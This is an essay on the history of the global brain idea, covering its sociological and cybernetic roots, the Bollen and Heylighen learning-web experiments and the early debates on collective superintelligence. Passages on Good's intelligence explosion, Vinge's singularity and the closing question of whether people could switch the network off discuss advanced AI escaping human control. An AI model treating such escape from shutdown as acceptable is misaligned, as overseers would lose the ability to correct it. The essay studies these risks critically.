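# The Global Brain and Early Debates on Collective Superintelligence as an AI Risk

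## What the global brain is and where the idea came from

The global brain is the network of all people, computers and communication links, regarded as one system that processes information and solves problems. The idea grew out of nineteenth-century sociology, plans for a world encyclopaedia and religious speculation about evolution. It took its modern form in the 1990s, when the Internet provided a concrete example. In 1996 a small group of researchers called the Global Brain Group began debating the idea on a closed mailing list. They asked whether such a system could escape human control, whose values it would follow, and whether machines would come to dominate it. Other writers were asking similar questions about a single machine far more intelligent than any person, and the two discussions came together in the first arguments over how to make advanced AI safe.

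Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* summarises the idea conveniently. Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote it in 2000, largely from the mailing list's discussions. He says the network already does some of what a brain does: it makes decisions, learns new connections and discovers new ideas, with no person, organisation or computer in charge. This is a case of collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems that its members cannot solve alone. Ants are the usual example, since a colony is surprisingly capable even though each ant has little intelligence. Heylighen says even a society without computers has a kind of collective mind, because ideas change and improve as they pass from person to person. He thinks global media have cut the time this takes to produce a new insight from decades to hours.

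The term "global brain" has a narrow and a wide sense, which are easily confused. In the narrow sense, it is the set of algorithms that make the web intelligent, for instance by working out which pages belong together. In the wide sense, it is the whole human community acting through the network, which can do things no such algorithm can, such as adopting a law to limit carbon dioxide. The difference matters for any argument about risk. The claim that the global brain will want what humanity wants is close to true by definition in the wide sense, but in the narrow sense it is a claim about software that would have to be checked. Even in the wide sense, a crowd can bring about results that nobody in it wanted.

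Heylighen's historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, groups the idea's sources into three lines of thought, and he finds something missing in each. One treats society as an organism, another aims at a universal store of knowledge, and the third expects a higher mind to emerge as people become more closely connected.

### Society as an organism

A superorganism is an organism made of organisms. Biologists use the word for ant nests and beehives, but here it means human society together with its tools and infrastructure. In this analogy, industrial plants digest raw materials, roads and railways carry the products like blood, and the police and army act as an immune system. The comparison between society and an organism goes back at least to Aristotle.

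The British philosopher Herbert Spencer compared societies to organisms at length in his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896). A society, like an animal, grows, becomes more complex, develops parts that depend more and more on each other, and far outlives those parts. But Spencer thought the comparison failed for the mind, because consciousness sits in a small part of a higher animal but is spread through every member of a society. Heylighen thinks Spencer missed the idea of a global brain because he had no concept of a global information network. Heylighen may be right, but Spencer's objection still applies to the Internet, which connects people without moving their feeling and thinking into a central organ.

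Sociologists later dropped the analogy, partly for political reasons. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa had used it to calm the plebeians, telling them that hands should not rebel against the rest of the body. Marxists saw that it could excuse any status quo. Defenders of free markets disliked it too, since it seemed to turn individuals into little cells of a collective.

The idea came back through systems theory. James Grier Miller's *Living Systems* (1978) listed the functions that any living system must perform, from a cell to a country. The French futurologist Joël de Rosnay traced the flows of energy, matter and information through the "global organism", and later described a planetary brain for the cybiont, his name for an organism made up of humans and machines. The biologist Gregory Stock called a similar organism Metaman in a 1993 book full of statistics on economic and technical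 progress. Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, an annotated bibliography, calls it an optimistic picture. De Rosnay and Stock included machines in the organism, whereas Spencer had written of people and their institutions.

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) offers a test of whether society is literally alive that does not rely on analogy. He borrows autopoiesis, or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. By this criterion, a system is alive if its network of processes keeps producing its own components. Society qualifies because people and artefacts produce more people and artefacts. No single country or company does, because each imports people, goods or knowledge from outside. Only global society comes close to producing everything it needs, and even it burns fuel that plants laid down millions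 of years ago, so Heylighen speaks of degrees of autopoiesis.

Yet he concedes that humans are much more independent than ants. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* compares society to slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live together or alone. In the 2007 paper he says that whether society strictly is a superorganism matters less than whether it is useful to model it as one. This weaker claim is sensible, but a model may be useful for predicting trade flows and still give no reason to expect that the thing modelled will have a mind.

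### A universal store of knowledge

The encyclopaedists wanted to collect and organise human knowledge. In the eighteenth century, Diderot and d'Alembert tried to put the knowledge of their time into one published work, but by the end of the nineteenth there was too much for that. Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of information science, instead designed a system of documents joined by links. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe, and everything about man, as it was produced, so that anyone could call up a passage on a screen from an armchair. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia with a large staff constantly improving its index. He expected it to give humanity a common understanding and so lead to peace.

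Neither man knew what technology would make this possible, though they speculated about microfilm, filing systems and the telephone. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described a desk-sized memory aid with associative links, but it was designed for a single user. Douglas Engelbart built the first true hypertext system in the 1960s. Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web of 1991 combined a simple document format with a universal scheme of addresses, so that a page on one computer could link directly to a page on another.

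Heylighen argues that this line of thought relies too much on rational planning, because knowledge changes, depends on context, and does not fit any single filing scheme. He thinks Wikipedia, which volunteers write without a central plan, comes close to the world memory that Otlet and Wells wanted but is still far from an active, autonomous brain. People can also read the same encyclopaedia and still fight, so shared knowledge does not guarantee peace.

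### A higher mind

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, made the idea more ambitious. He proposed a law of complexity-consciousness, under which evolution produces systems with more and more connections between their parts, and consciousness increases with those connections. In his account, the biosphere gives way to the noosphere, the global network of thoughts, information and communication, in which humanity becomes a kind of super-consciousness. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works appeared only after his death in 1955.

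Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religion, restated Teilhard's ideas in simpler terms and coined the phrase "global brain". Accounts differ on whether he did so in 1982 or 1983 because his book has two titles. The first edition, published in Britain, was *The Awakening Earth* (Russell, 1982), and a 1983 edition was titled *The Global Brain*. Russell emphasised meditation and other ways of raising consciousness, but he also claimed that a new level of organisation tends to appear once about 10 billion units are tightly but flexibly coupled. A simple cell has roughly that many atoms, the cortex of the human brain has roughly that many nerve cells, and the world's population was growing towards that number.

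In *Towards a Global Brain*, a chapter he later revised to cover the web, Russell also compares humanity's development to that of the fetal brain. Nerve cells in the fetal brain multiply for about five weeks, then begin connecting to each other. Because human population growth is slowing and telecommunications are spreading, he infers that humanity has entered the connecting phase. He expected the web to eventually learn and think for itself.

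The physicist Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Cathleen Barczys, who had studied brain waves, applied the argument to the Internet in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (1995). They pointed out that Russell had treated computers as links between people, whereas they counted computers as active processors of information alongside people. They treated a user with a workstation as the basic unit. They also envisioned researchers connecting simulation models to live data across the network and applying them to crises such as the war in Bosnia.

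Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted that a network would suddenly become a brain when it passed a threshold. The threshold would depend on the number of nodes, the connections per node, the type of connection and the level of activity. They gave no value for any of these, so nobody could tell whether the network had reached it. They did suggest a symptom, bursts of synchronised activity like those in a perceiving brain. Their nearest example was the breaking of RSA-129, a famous cipher problem, by students at MIT and some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries over eight months. This showed collective intelligence, but the volunteers knew what they were doing and why, so it is poor evidence of a mind above them. Mayer-Kress and Barczys also wondered whether users could ever sense such a mind, since a neuron is presumably unaware of the thought it helps to produce.

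The figure of 10 billion is poorly supported. Heylighen objects that the human brain contains about 100 billion neurons, though Russell was counting only the cortex. The figure for the cell leaves out water, and Mayer-Kress and Barczys note that a single *E. coli* bacterium holds about 40 billion water molecules. Heylighen's better objection is that even an accurate count of parts would not explain how or why they would organise themselves into something new.

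### Turchin and the metasystem transition

Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, tried to explain how. Heylighen treats him separately, as the founder of an approach that combines evolutionary theory with cybernetics, the study of communication and control in complex systems. Turchin's central concept, from his 1977 book, is the metasystem transition, the step at which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control.

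Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, by Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, defines it as follows. Take a system S and make copies of it, possibly with variations. Unite the copies in a new system S′ which also contains a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and how many of them there are. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. If A is the activity at the top level of the old system, the transition creates a new activity A′:

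control of A = A′

The standard example is the origin of animals. A cell that can survive on its own divides, and at some point the copies stay together instead of drifting apart. At first their only control is that they stick to one another, and no separate part directs them. This works, so the number of cells in each body grows from a few to millions or more. The cells then specialise and form tissues, the tissues form organs, and hormones and nerves come to regulate the whole body. Turchin (1991) adds that the controlling organ usually consists of modified members of the original population. Nerve cells, for example, are modified cells, much as army officers are soldiers with special training.

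Turchin saw the same step throughout the history of life, with control of one level producing the next. Control of position gives movement, and control of movement gives the simple reflex. At higher levels, control of association gives human thinking, and control of thinking gives culture. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, he regards humanity as a single super-being and calls the models that scientists build its "super-brain." He expected people to eventually connect their nervous systems directly. *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (Turchin and Joslyn, 1990) presents this as a choice that some will make and others will refuse.

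Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, describes a second route to a metasystem transition, symbiosis, in which the components are dissimilar from the start and were once independent. A network of humans and computers looks more like this than like a ball of identical cells. Sharov writes that success by either route depends on whether cooperation between the components is stable under evolution.

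The theory's hardest problem is cooperation. A free rider benefits from other people's efforts without contributing, and will outcompete the contributors unless something stops it. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald T. Campbell concluded in 1995 that humanity was not yet a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to becoming one. They proposed conformist pressure as a partial remedy. In a group whose members communicate closely, the majority imposes its rules, and a free rider is usually a minority of one. Groups with more cooperative rules then do better than their rivals, and communication technology extends the group to more people. The Australian evolutionist John Stewart added in 2000 that even a selfish ruler gains by suppressing cheats, because a warlord needs a thriving community to keep his territory.

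These mechanisms are real, but they work by competition between groups, and a single global society has no rival. Conformity also enforces whatever the majority believes and reduces the variety of opinion that makes a crowd smarter than its members.

A further difficulty is that Turchin defines a metasystem as controlling its parts, while Heylighen's FAQ presents the global brain as a prime example of a metasystem transition and also says that nobody controls the network. Both can be true if the control is diffuse, as it is in a market or was among the early cells that only stuck together. But animals evolved beyond that stage, and their cells lost their independence along the way. The analogy is therefore a reason for concern about what happens to individual people, unless it is so loose that it tells us rather little about the future.

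### Amplifying minds or building one

The global brain's advocates saw their goal as intelligence amplification, the use of machines to extend human thinking, rather than the building of an artificial mind. According to the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, AI researchers wanted a system that would be intelligent on its own, and they had to put knowledge into it, a slow process that had held the field back for years. Global brain researchers would start from the knowledge already in documents and in people's heads. They also preferred open systems that organise themselves to the closed, preprogrammed ones of traditional AI.

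The two approaches differed more in purpose than in technique, since the same FAQ lists neural networks, software agents and data mining among the tools. The advantage in knowledge turned out to be temporary, because today's language models learned from much the same documents that the global brain was supposed to draw on. Principia Cybernetica Web leaves open whether amplification would lead to one human super-being or many enhanced individuals.

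The rival idea is a single machine that improves itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly uses its own intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Good's argument doesn't depend on a network or on cooperation among billions of people, but it does depend on each gain in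 intelligence making the next one achievable, which he asserted more than he showed.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up Good's argument in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. His Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict with present models. He expected the technical means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and thought that a machine of Good's kind would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Building an intelligent machine was one of four routes he listed. Large computer networks, together with their users, might also "wake up" as a superhuman entity, links between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge, too, called the routes through networks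 and interfaces intelligence amplification, and he thought the Internet, as a joint tool of humans and machines, might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else did.

Vinge's essay discusses both the global brain and the self-improving machine, three years before the Global Brain Group existed. The group's FAQ likens his Singularity to a global brain that becomes intelligent enough to improve its own thinking. A network that "woke up" in Vinge's sense would now be called a collective superintelligence, a system of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing human mind or group.

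Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, turned Good's proviso about docility into a research problem he called Friendly AI. By this he meant advanced AI designed to act for human benefit and to keep doing so as it changes itself.

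## A web that learns from its users: the experiments of Bollen and Heylighen

None of the early proposals for a global brain was very clear about how the network would learn, think or solve problems, as Heylighen complained in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*. He and Johan Bollen tried to work out how it could. In 1995 they put online a web of 150 pages whose links changed according to the paths visitors took through it.

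The web of the time had nothing like this. Authors added links by hand, and a link stayed the same whether thousands of people followed it or nobody did. Bollen and Heylighen thought this was why the web kept growing without becoming better organised. No author knew more than a tiny part of it. Its readers were constantly making small judgements about which pages belonged together, but the web did not record them.

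### Three rules for strengthening links

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that learning strengthens the connection between two nerve cells that are active at nearly the same time. In *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen applied this to web pages by counting a page as active when someone visits it. If the same person visits two pages in quick succession, the link between them gets stronger.

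In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) turned the principle into three rules. Let S(A,B) be the strength of the link from page A to page B. Links run one way, so S(A,B) and S(B,A) can differ.

- Frequency: if a visitor goes from A to B, then S(A,B) becomes S(A,B) + 1.
- Transitivity: if a visitor goes from A to B and then to C, then S(A,C) becomes S(A,C) + 0.5.
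- Symmetry: if a visitor goes from A to B, then S(B,A) becomes S(B,A) + 0.3.

Frequency rewards links that people use. Transitivity and symmetry strengthen links that nobody has used yet, and they give smaller bonuses because the inferred associations may be wrong. For example, someone who goes from "cat" to "milk" and then to "cheese" has not shown that cats and cheese are closely related. Bollen and Heylighen admitted that the values 0.5 and 0.3 were largely arbitrary, and they presumed that the exact numbers did not matter much. No rule weakens a link, so an unpopular link falls in the ranking only when others overtake it.

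Suppose there are three pages, School, Book and Paper, and every link starts at zero. The first visitor goes from School to Book to Paper, the second goes straight from School to Paper, and the third goes from Paper to Book. The strengths then develop like this:

| Link | After visitor 1 | After visitor 2 | After visitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School → Book | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| School → Paper | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
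| Book → School | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Book → Paper | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Paper → School | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Paper → Book | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The first visitor never went directly from School to Paper, but transitivity gave that link half a point, which could be enough to put it on the School page's list. The second visitor then used the link, and Paper moved above Book.

Each update involves only pages one or two steps apart, but over time the rules can link pages that started far apart. Once the link from A to C is visible, someone may follow it and go on to D, which strengthens the link from A to D, and so on along the path.

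### Searching by spreading activation

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, called this the learning web, and wanted to add a "thinking" web on top of it. Their method was spreading activation, which earlier researchers had used to model memory and retrieve documents. The searcher picks a few pages and gives each some activation. The activation flows along links to other pages, more along strong links than weak ones, and the pages that collect the most activation are the answer.

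In mathematical terms, this is repeated multiplication of a vector by a matrix. Let the row vector a hold the activation of every page, and let W be the matrix of link strengths, with W(i,j) the strength of the link from page i to page j. One step is

a′ = aW, or for each page j, a′(j) = Σᵢ a(i) × W(i,j)

The three visitors above left this matrix:

| From \ to | School | Book | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
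| School | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Book | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

A search for School and Paper together starts from a = (1, 0, 1). After one step:

- School: (1 × 0) + (0 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.3) = 0.3
- Book: (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1.3) = 2.3
- Paper: (1 × 1.5) + (0 × 1.3) + (1 × 0) = 1.5

So a′ = (0.3, 2.3, 1.5), and Book ranks highest although it was not in the query. The total activation has also grown from 2 to 4.1, and with these weights it would keep growing at every step. Heylighen and Bollen therefore proposed dividing a page's activation among its links and stopping once the amounts fell below a threshold. Stopping early also helps because, in a well-connected network, many repetitions bring the ranking closer to one fixed order, whatever the query was.

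The method gave sensible results on the network that the 1995 visitors had trained. In *Finding words through spreading activation*, Bollen and Heylighen (1998) reported that "paper" and "education" together activated "book" most strongly, and that "work", "room" and "building" activated "office".

Heylighen and Bollen hoped for much more from the full web. They imagined a dog owner whose pet keeps licking the mirror. No page mentions this habit, but activation would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and so reach a page about animals that like to touch glass. They concluded that such searches should find the answer to practically any question that already had one somewhere. This is too optimistic even as a description of the design, because spreading activation finds pages related to a question but cannot check whether they answer it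 or whether their contents are true.

### What the 1995 experiments found

The pages in the experiment were single words, the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts. The matrix of links therefore had 150 × 150, or 22,500, entries, which Bollen and Heylighen initially set to tiny random values. A visitor landed on a random word, saw the ten words with the strongest links from it, in order of strength, and was asked to choose the one most closely associated with the current word. This led to a new page with its own ten words, and visitors went on until they got bored, usually after about ten choices. They could ask for ten more words, but only about one in four did so for any given list.

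Bollen and Heylighen recruited volunteers through newsgroups and mailing lists and ran the experiment twice, with new random values each time. The first run used only frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry. *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* reports 4,600 requests in the first run and at least 6,000 in the second. Bollen and Heylighen estimated about 600 participants per run by assuming that everyone came once and made ten choices, but that figure fits the second run better than the first.

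Both networks became ordered quickly. In the second run, the list for "mind" started with "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After visitors had made 600 choices across the whole network, it started with "thought", "idea" and "research". After 4,200, it read "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view", "education". Most of the change in both networks came within roughly the first 1,800 choices, partly because a bonus of 1 matters less as the totals grow.

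Bollen and Heylighen then looked for groups of tightly linked words in the second network and found nine. One contained "century", "day", "evening", "week" and other words for time, and another contained "authority", "control", "power" and "influence". They compared some of the groups to Kant's categories and suggested that a computer could do this kind of philosophical analysis automatically. But they had supplied the group names themselves, and a third of the grouped words fell into a single group, "cognition", perhaps because the source texts leaned towards intellectual subjects.

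The network also seems to have learned its visitors' stereotypes, though Bollen and Heylighen did not discuss this. It grouped "man" and "boy" with "life" and "health", and "woman", "girl", "wife" and "mother" with "house", "family" and "bed". The split was imperfect, since the second group also included "father" and "friend".

An obvious worry about the design is that people tend to click whatever is at the top of a list, which keeps it at the top. If this effect were strong enough, the final network would mostly reflect the random values it started with. Three results suggest that it did not:

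- The two runs started from different random values, and their word groups still overlapped by 76 per cent.
- The correlation between the two final sets of link strengths was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation.
- At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second network began as guesses by transitivity or symmetry, before visitors took them up.

Bollen and Heylighen were careful about this and wrote that two experiments were not an adequate sample.

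They also found a distortion, which they called the attractor effect. Words with many incoming links drew most of the traffic, so their lists improved, while other words had few visitors and stayed badly connected. In the first run, almost every path ended in the same cluster. Symmetry reduced this effect in the second run, because each popular link into the cluster now created a weaker link out of it.

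Neither run could show that the network matched people's actual associations, because nobody had measured those separately. Bollen and Heylighen therefore wrote a program that browsed according to a known map of associations, and had it train 20 new networks with 3,000 choices each. The networks correlated 0.79 with one another on average and 0.82 with the program's map. The map came from the networks that human visitors had trained. Bollen and Heylighen defended this apparent circularity by arguing that any well-structured map would have worked, which is a fair answer if the question is whether the rules can recover a map. The simulation does not show whether the original networks had recovered anyone's actual associations.

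The rules extracted a shared pattern from hundreds of strangers who never communicated, and nobody designed the result. This is limited evidence of collective intelligence, because any fluent speaker of English could have written a good list for "mind" in a minute. The experiment did not test whether the visitors together could solve anything that was beyond each of them, or even whether people find things faster in a web that has adapted to them. It is plausible that the full web would do more, because no single person knows all its pages and its readers' combined choices would contain knowledge that none of them has, but this is an extrapolation from an experiment with 150 common nouns.

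### Does the majority decide?

If links grow stronger with use, unusual ideas may lose out to popular ones. Bollen and Heylighen called this criticism misdirected. They pointed out that the rules would leave an author's own links alone and only add suggestions. They also argued that a link competes only with other links on the same page. The readers of a page on an obscure subject are mostly people who care about that subject, and as a group they may well know more about it than the page's author. In the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen added that even the most eccentric minorities could use the system to find each other, giving Trotskyites and quantum gravity researchers as examples.

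The point about small communities is sound, and the web has since proved very good at bringing eccentrics together. The claim that the system only adds possibilities is much weaker. Heylighen himself writes in the FAQ that information is becoming abundant while attention stays scarce. If so, ten new links at the bottom of a page will draw readers away from the links already there. For any given list in the experiment, about three visitors out of four stopped at the first ten words, so a word in fortieth place was available but rarely seen. Small communities don't avoid this problem, because specialists also have majority and minority preferences.

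Bollen and Heylighen had a better remedy, though they only sketched it. Each user would train a small personal network on their own computer, and the system would order links by combining their personal and collective strengths. Readers with unusual interests would see a different order from everyone else, and no central owner would hold their profiles.

### What happened instead

The learning web never spread to the web at large. The standard protocol gave a server the address of the page a visitor had come from, but transitivity also requires the page before that, and the server holding that earlier page has to receive a signal to strengthen its link. This would have required thousands of independent servers to adopt a new standard. Heylighen saw that one huge database of everyone's browsing, like those kept by Google or by Alexa, a recommendation service of the time, would avoid the problem.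 He thought it would suit the global brain poorly and would probably be only a short-term solution. The centralized approach was easier, as he recognized, but it lasted longer than he expected.

In a 2011 interview for H+ Magazine, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested to Heylighen that Google would not explain its rankings because doing so would give away its formulas. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was "a major obstacle" to a true global brain. It made self-serving manipulation hard for outsiders to detect, such as a company ranking an item higher because its owner had paid. It also kept outsiders from improving the systems. He strongly suspected that YouTube's recommendations could be much better, but could not show it without knowing how they worked.

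Secrecy matters because Heylighen assumed openness when he argued that the system would be harmless. In the FAQ he wrote that the intelligent web "only gives advice, which you can take or leave". In the interview he added that it should be able to explain its ordering, so that people could evaluate the advice and reject it if they liked. Goertzel doubted this would be enough, since nobody has time to become conscious of every influence on them.

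A randomised experiment on the social network X bears on this disagreement. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025) changed the order of people's feeds without the company's help. The 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile.

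The treatment lasted seven days, following three days with an unchanged feed. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feed and left the control group's feed unchanged. In the other, with 529 people, it added an average of about 11 hostile posts a day to the treated group's feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

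The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Anger and sadness also moved in the expected directions while people were reading, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

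Two degrees out of a hundred is small, and both intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, which makes them sound larger, partly because the national average moves so slowly. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or build up over time. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Researchers who gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 election, for instance, found no effect on polarisation.

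Even so, the result counts against the claim that a ranking only gives advice. Nobody forced the participants to read anything, so Heylighen was right about compulsion. But people can only take or leave advice if they realise they are getting it, and about 74 per cent of the participants noticed no effect on their experience, although this figure includes the control groups, whose rankings did not change. The experiment that reduced hostile posts is especially relevant to the idea that a system is harmless as long as it takes nothing away. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team had not removed any posts. Participants could still find every post if they scrolled down far enough, yet the new order changed how they felt about their opponents.

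The study also partly addresses Heylighen's complaint about secrecy. Piccardi and colleagues never saw X's formula, but they could still measure how a different ranking affected people because the extension changed the feed after it reached the user's browser.

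## The Global Brain Group and its answers to fears, 1996 to 2000

The Global Brain Group grew out of the Principia Cybernetica Project, which also hosted the learning web. Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen started the project in 1989 to develop a philosophy based on cybernetics, and they wanted people around the world to write it together over computer networks. According to Goertzel (2000) in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, they expected a global brain to emerge from the Internet and thought one of the brain's early tasks should be to work out a philosophy that could make sense of a global brain.

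Critics suspected the project of totalitarianism before it had a website. When Turchin and Joslyn announced it on a mailing list in autumn 1989, Joseph Goguen objected to words such as "control", "hierarchy" and "integration", which he took as signs of a dangerous ideology. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica*, they replied that they meant these words in a technical sense, and that a metasystem transition increases the freedom of the system that undergoes it. But a system can gain freedom while its parts lose it, as happened to cells when they became parts of animals.

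### A closed list

The group began its discussions in the autumn of 1996. In the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen names himself and Ben Goertzel as its founders and himself as chair. The project's page *Organizations Associated with Principia Cybernetica* names the same two founders. Goertzel credits Heylighen alone with founding the group, both in a profile of Heylighen and in his introduction to the 2011 interview for H+ Magazine.

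At first the list was open only to scientists who had published serious work on the global brain. There were about ten of them, and Goertzel, in *Francis Heylighen*, recalls that they didn't write much, so they agreed to admit other people they approved. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Subscription to the Global Brain mailing list* (1997) asks applicants for at least half a page on their interest in the subject. Heylighen subscribed each new member by hand and circulated the application as an introduction. He said he kept the list closed to maintain a high signal-to-noise ratio.

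In the FAQ he describes the group as a steering committee for the mailing list, but says its main function is to be an "authoritative" body that can make itself heard when important decisions come up. Nobody outside the group had chosen its members, so its authority rested on their publications.

According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Sample Issue of 2-monthly PCP-news* (1996), Bruce Edmonds, who helped run several of the project's lists, put an archive of the discussions online. No copy of that archive has turned up, so the main evidence of what members argued about is the FAQ and a few messages that Goertzel quoted elsewhere. The FAQ draws on the members' discussions and on material from Turchin, Joslyn and the futurist Jerome Glenn. Heylighen warned that it was biased by his own understanding and that some members might disagree with his answers.

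### The Memesis dispute

Heylighen had faced harsher critics in public a few months before the list began. The Austrian art and technology festival Ars Electronica chose "Memesis" as its 1996 theme, from "meme", an idea or habit that spreads from person to person by copying. The festival opened an online discussion on 15 April (Ars Electronica, 1996), and Rhizome's *Net Discussion on MEMESIS* lists Heylighen on the panel.

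The festival's announcement had claimed that genes unable to cope with complex technology would not survive the next millennium. The art collective Critical Art Ensemble, in *Nihilism in the Flesh*, called this "some of the most frightening authoritarian language since the Final Solution". They argued that biological evolution is blind, whereas powerful people largely plan social change. Saying that homeless people are losing out to natural selection, for example, hides the decisions that leave them without homes. Hans-Cees Speel, a memetics researcher in Delft, replied in *Re: Nihilism in the Flesh/no way* that a description of who survives is not a recommendation about who should. Speel's distinction is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the description itself leaves out who made the decisions.

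Richard Barbrook of the University of Westminster made a related objection in *Never Mind the Cyberbollocks*. He said the theory of memes treated people as empty vessels and denied that they could shape their own future. He thought talk of new silicon life distracted from practical questions, such as who would own the Internet and who would get access to it. A participant who signed as Onar agreed, in *Re: Never Mind the Cyberbollocks*, that comparing ideas to viruses was a modern version of demonic possession. But he pointed out that separate organisms had merged into larger ones several times, as when single cells formed animals, and said it was possible, though not inevitable, that people would do the same.

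In *Meme Cooperation on the Net*, posted to the forum on 12 July, Heylighen (1996) complained that critics wrongly took evolution to mean ruthless competition. A gene competes only with other versions of itself for the same place on a chromosome, and it cooperates with the genes elsewhere. He thought ideas behaved similarly. For example, the belief that the Earth is round competes with the belief that it is flat, but supports the belief that it circles the sun.

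He then made a prediction that fits badly with his later reassurances. The prediction rested on the pressure to conform that he and Campbell had described, which makes a small majority grow. They had found this effect in a mathematical model, and an even simpler one shows how it works. Suppose that in each round everyone asks three random people which of two beliefs they hold, and adopts the majority's answer. If a share p of the population holds the first belief, the share after one round is

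p′ = 3p² − 2p³

The share rises from 55 per cent to about 98 per cent over seven rounds. Separate groups can each settle on a different belief, which preserves some variety in the world. Heylighen argued that the global network would end this separation by letting everyone communicate with everyone. He thought the likely result was a "globally shared ideology", which would do for humanity roughly what shared genes do for the cells of a body.

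He added in brackets that only otherwise equivalent memes, such as conventions and standards, would become uniform. This makes the prediction much less alarming, but "ideology" is then an odd word for conventions and standards, and his own examples of competing groups of memes included Catholicism and Protestantism.

Joe Wheeler, a Canadian who worked on media theory, wrote to Heylighen privately with a more sympathetic criticism. He said that racism and religious fundamentalism spread very well and resist refutation, so a web that strengthened popular links could just as easily strengthen them. He suggested that the result might be a "Mediocre-brain". Heylighen shared the letter and his answer with the forum in *Re: Your contribution to AEC Memesis*. He conceded that the web was so far a brain only in metaphor, and that his system would probably speed up bad developments as well as good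 ones. But he was optimistic about evolution and believed that harmful ideas would lose in the long run, just as most bestsellers disappear within ten years while the really good books last.

The comparison with books is weak. Racism is much older than any bestseller, and an idea that eventually dies out can do terrible damage first. Pointing to surviving ideas as proof that good ideas survive is also circular, unless there is a separate way to tell which ones are good. Heylighen did say that people had a responsibility to criticise dangerous ideas, so he wasn't relying on selection alone.

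### Could people switch it off?

Heylighen dealt with these fears more systematically in the FAQ, first published in August 2000. He says that the global brain cannot escape control because it is not an autonomous system. He argues that its mind emerges from what everybody does, so everybody controls it, and that it would cease to exist if people decided to stop using the network.

This is true of all people together, but no individual has that power. Suppose a network has 1,000 users. Each gains 5 units of benefit from using it, but each person's use costs every one of the 1,000 users 0.01 units, perhaps by spreading false rumours. The results for one person are:

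- if everyone uses the network: 5 − (1,000 × 0.01) = −5
- if nobody uses it: 0
- if this person alone leaves: 0 − (999 × 0.01) = −9.99

All users would be better off if they left together, but a user who leaves alone gives up 5 units to save 0.01. The network can therefore continue even when all its users would prefer that it didn't exist.

Heylighen himself gives reasons to expect this sort of trap. Elsewhere in the FAQ he argues that something like a global brain will probably develop whether people want it or not, because those who join will gain a competitive advantage so large that others will have to imitate them. He accepts that some people may stay outside, as hermits do, but thinks few will resist the benefits. He also thinks it very unlikely that the world will split into rival global brains, so there would be no alternative network to join. If he is right, people could switch off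 the global brain only by agreeing to do it together, and the same competition would make that agreement very hard to reach.

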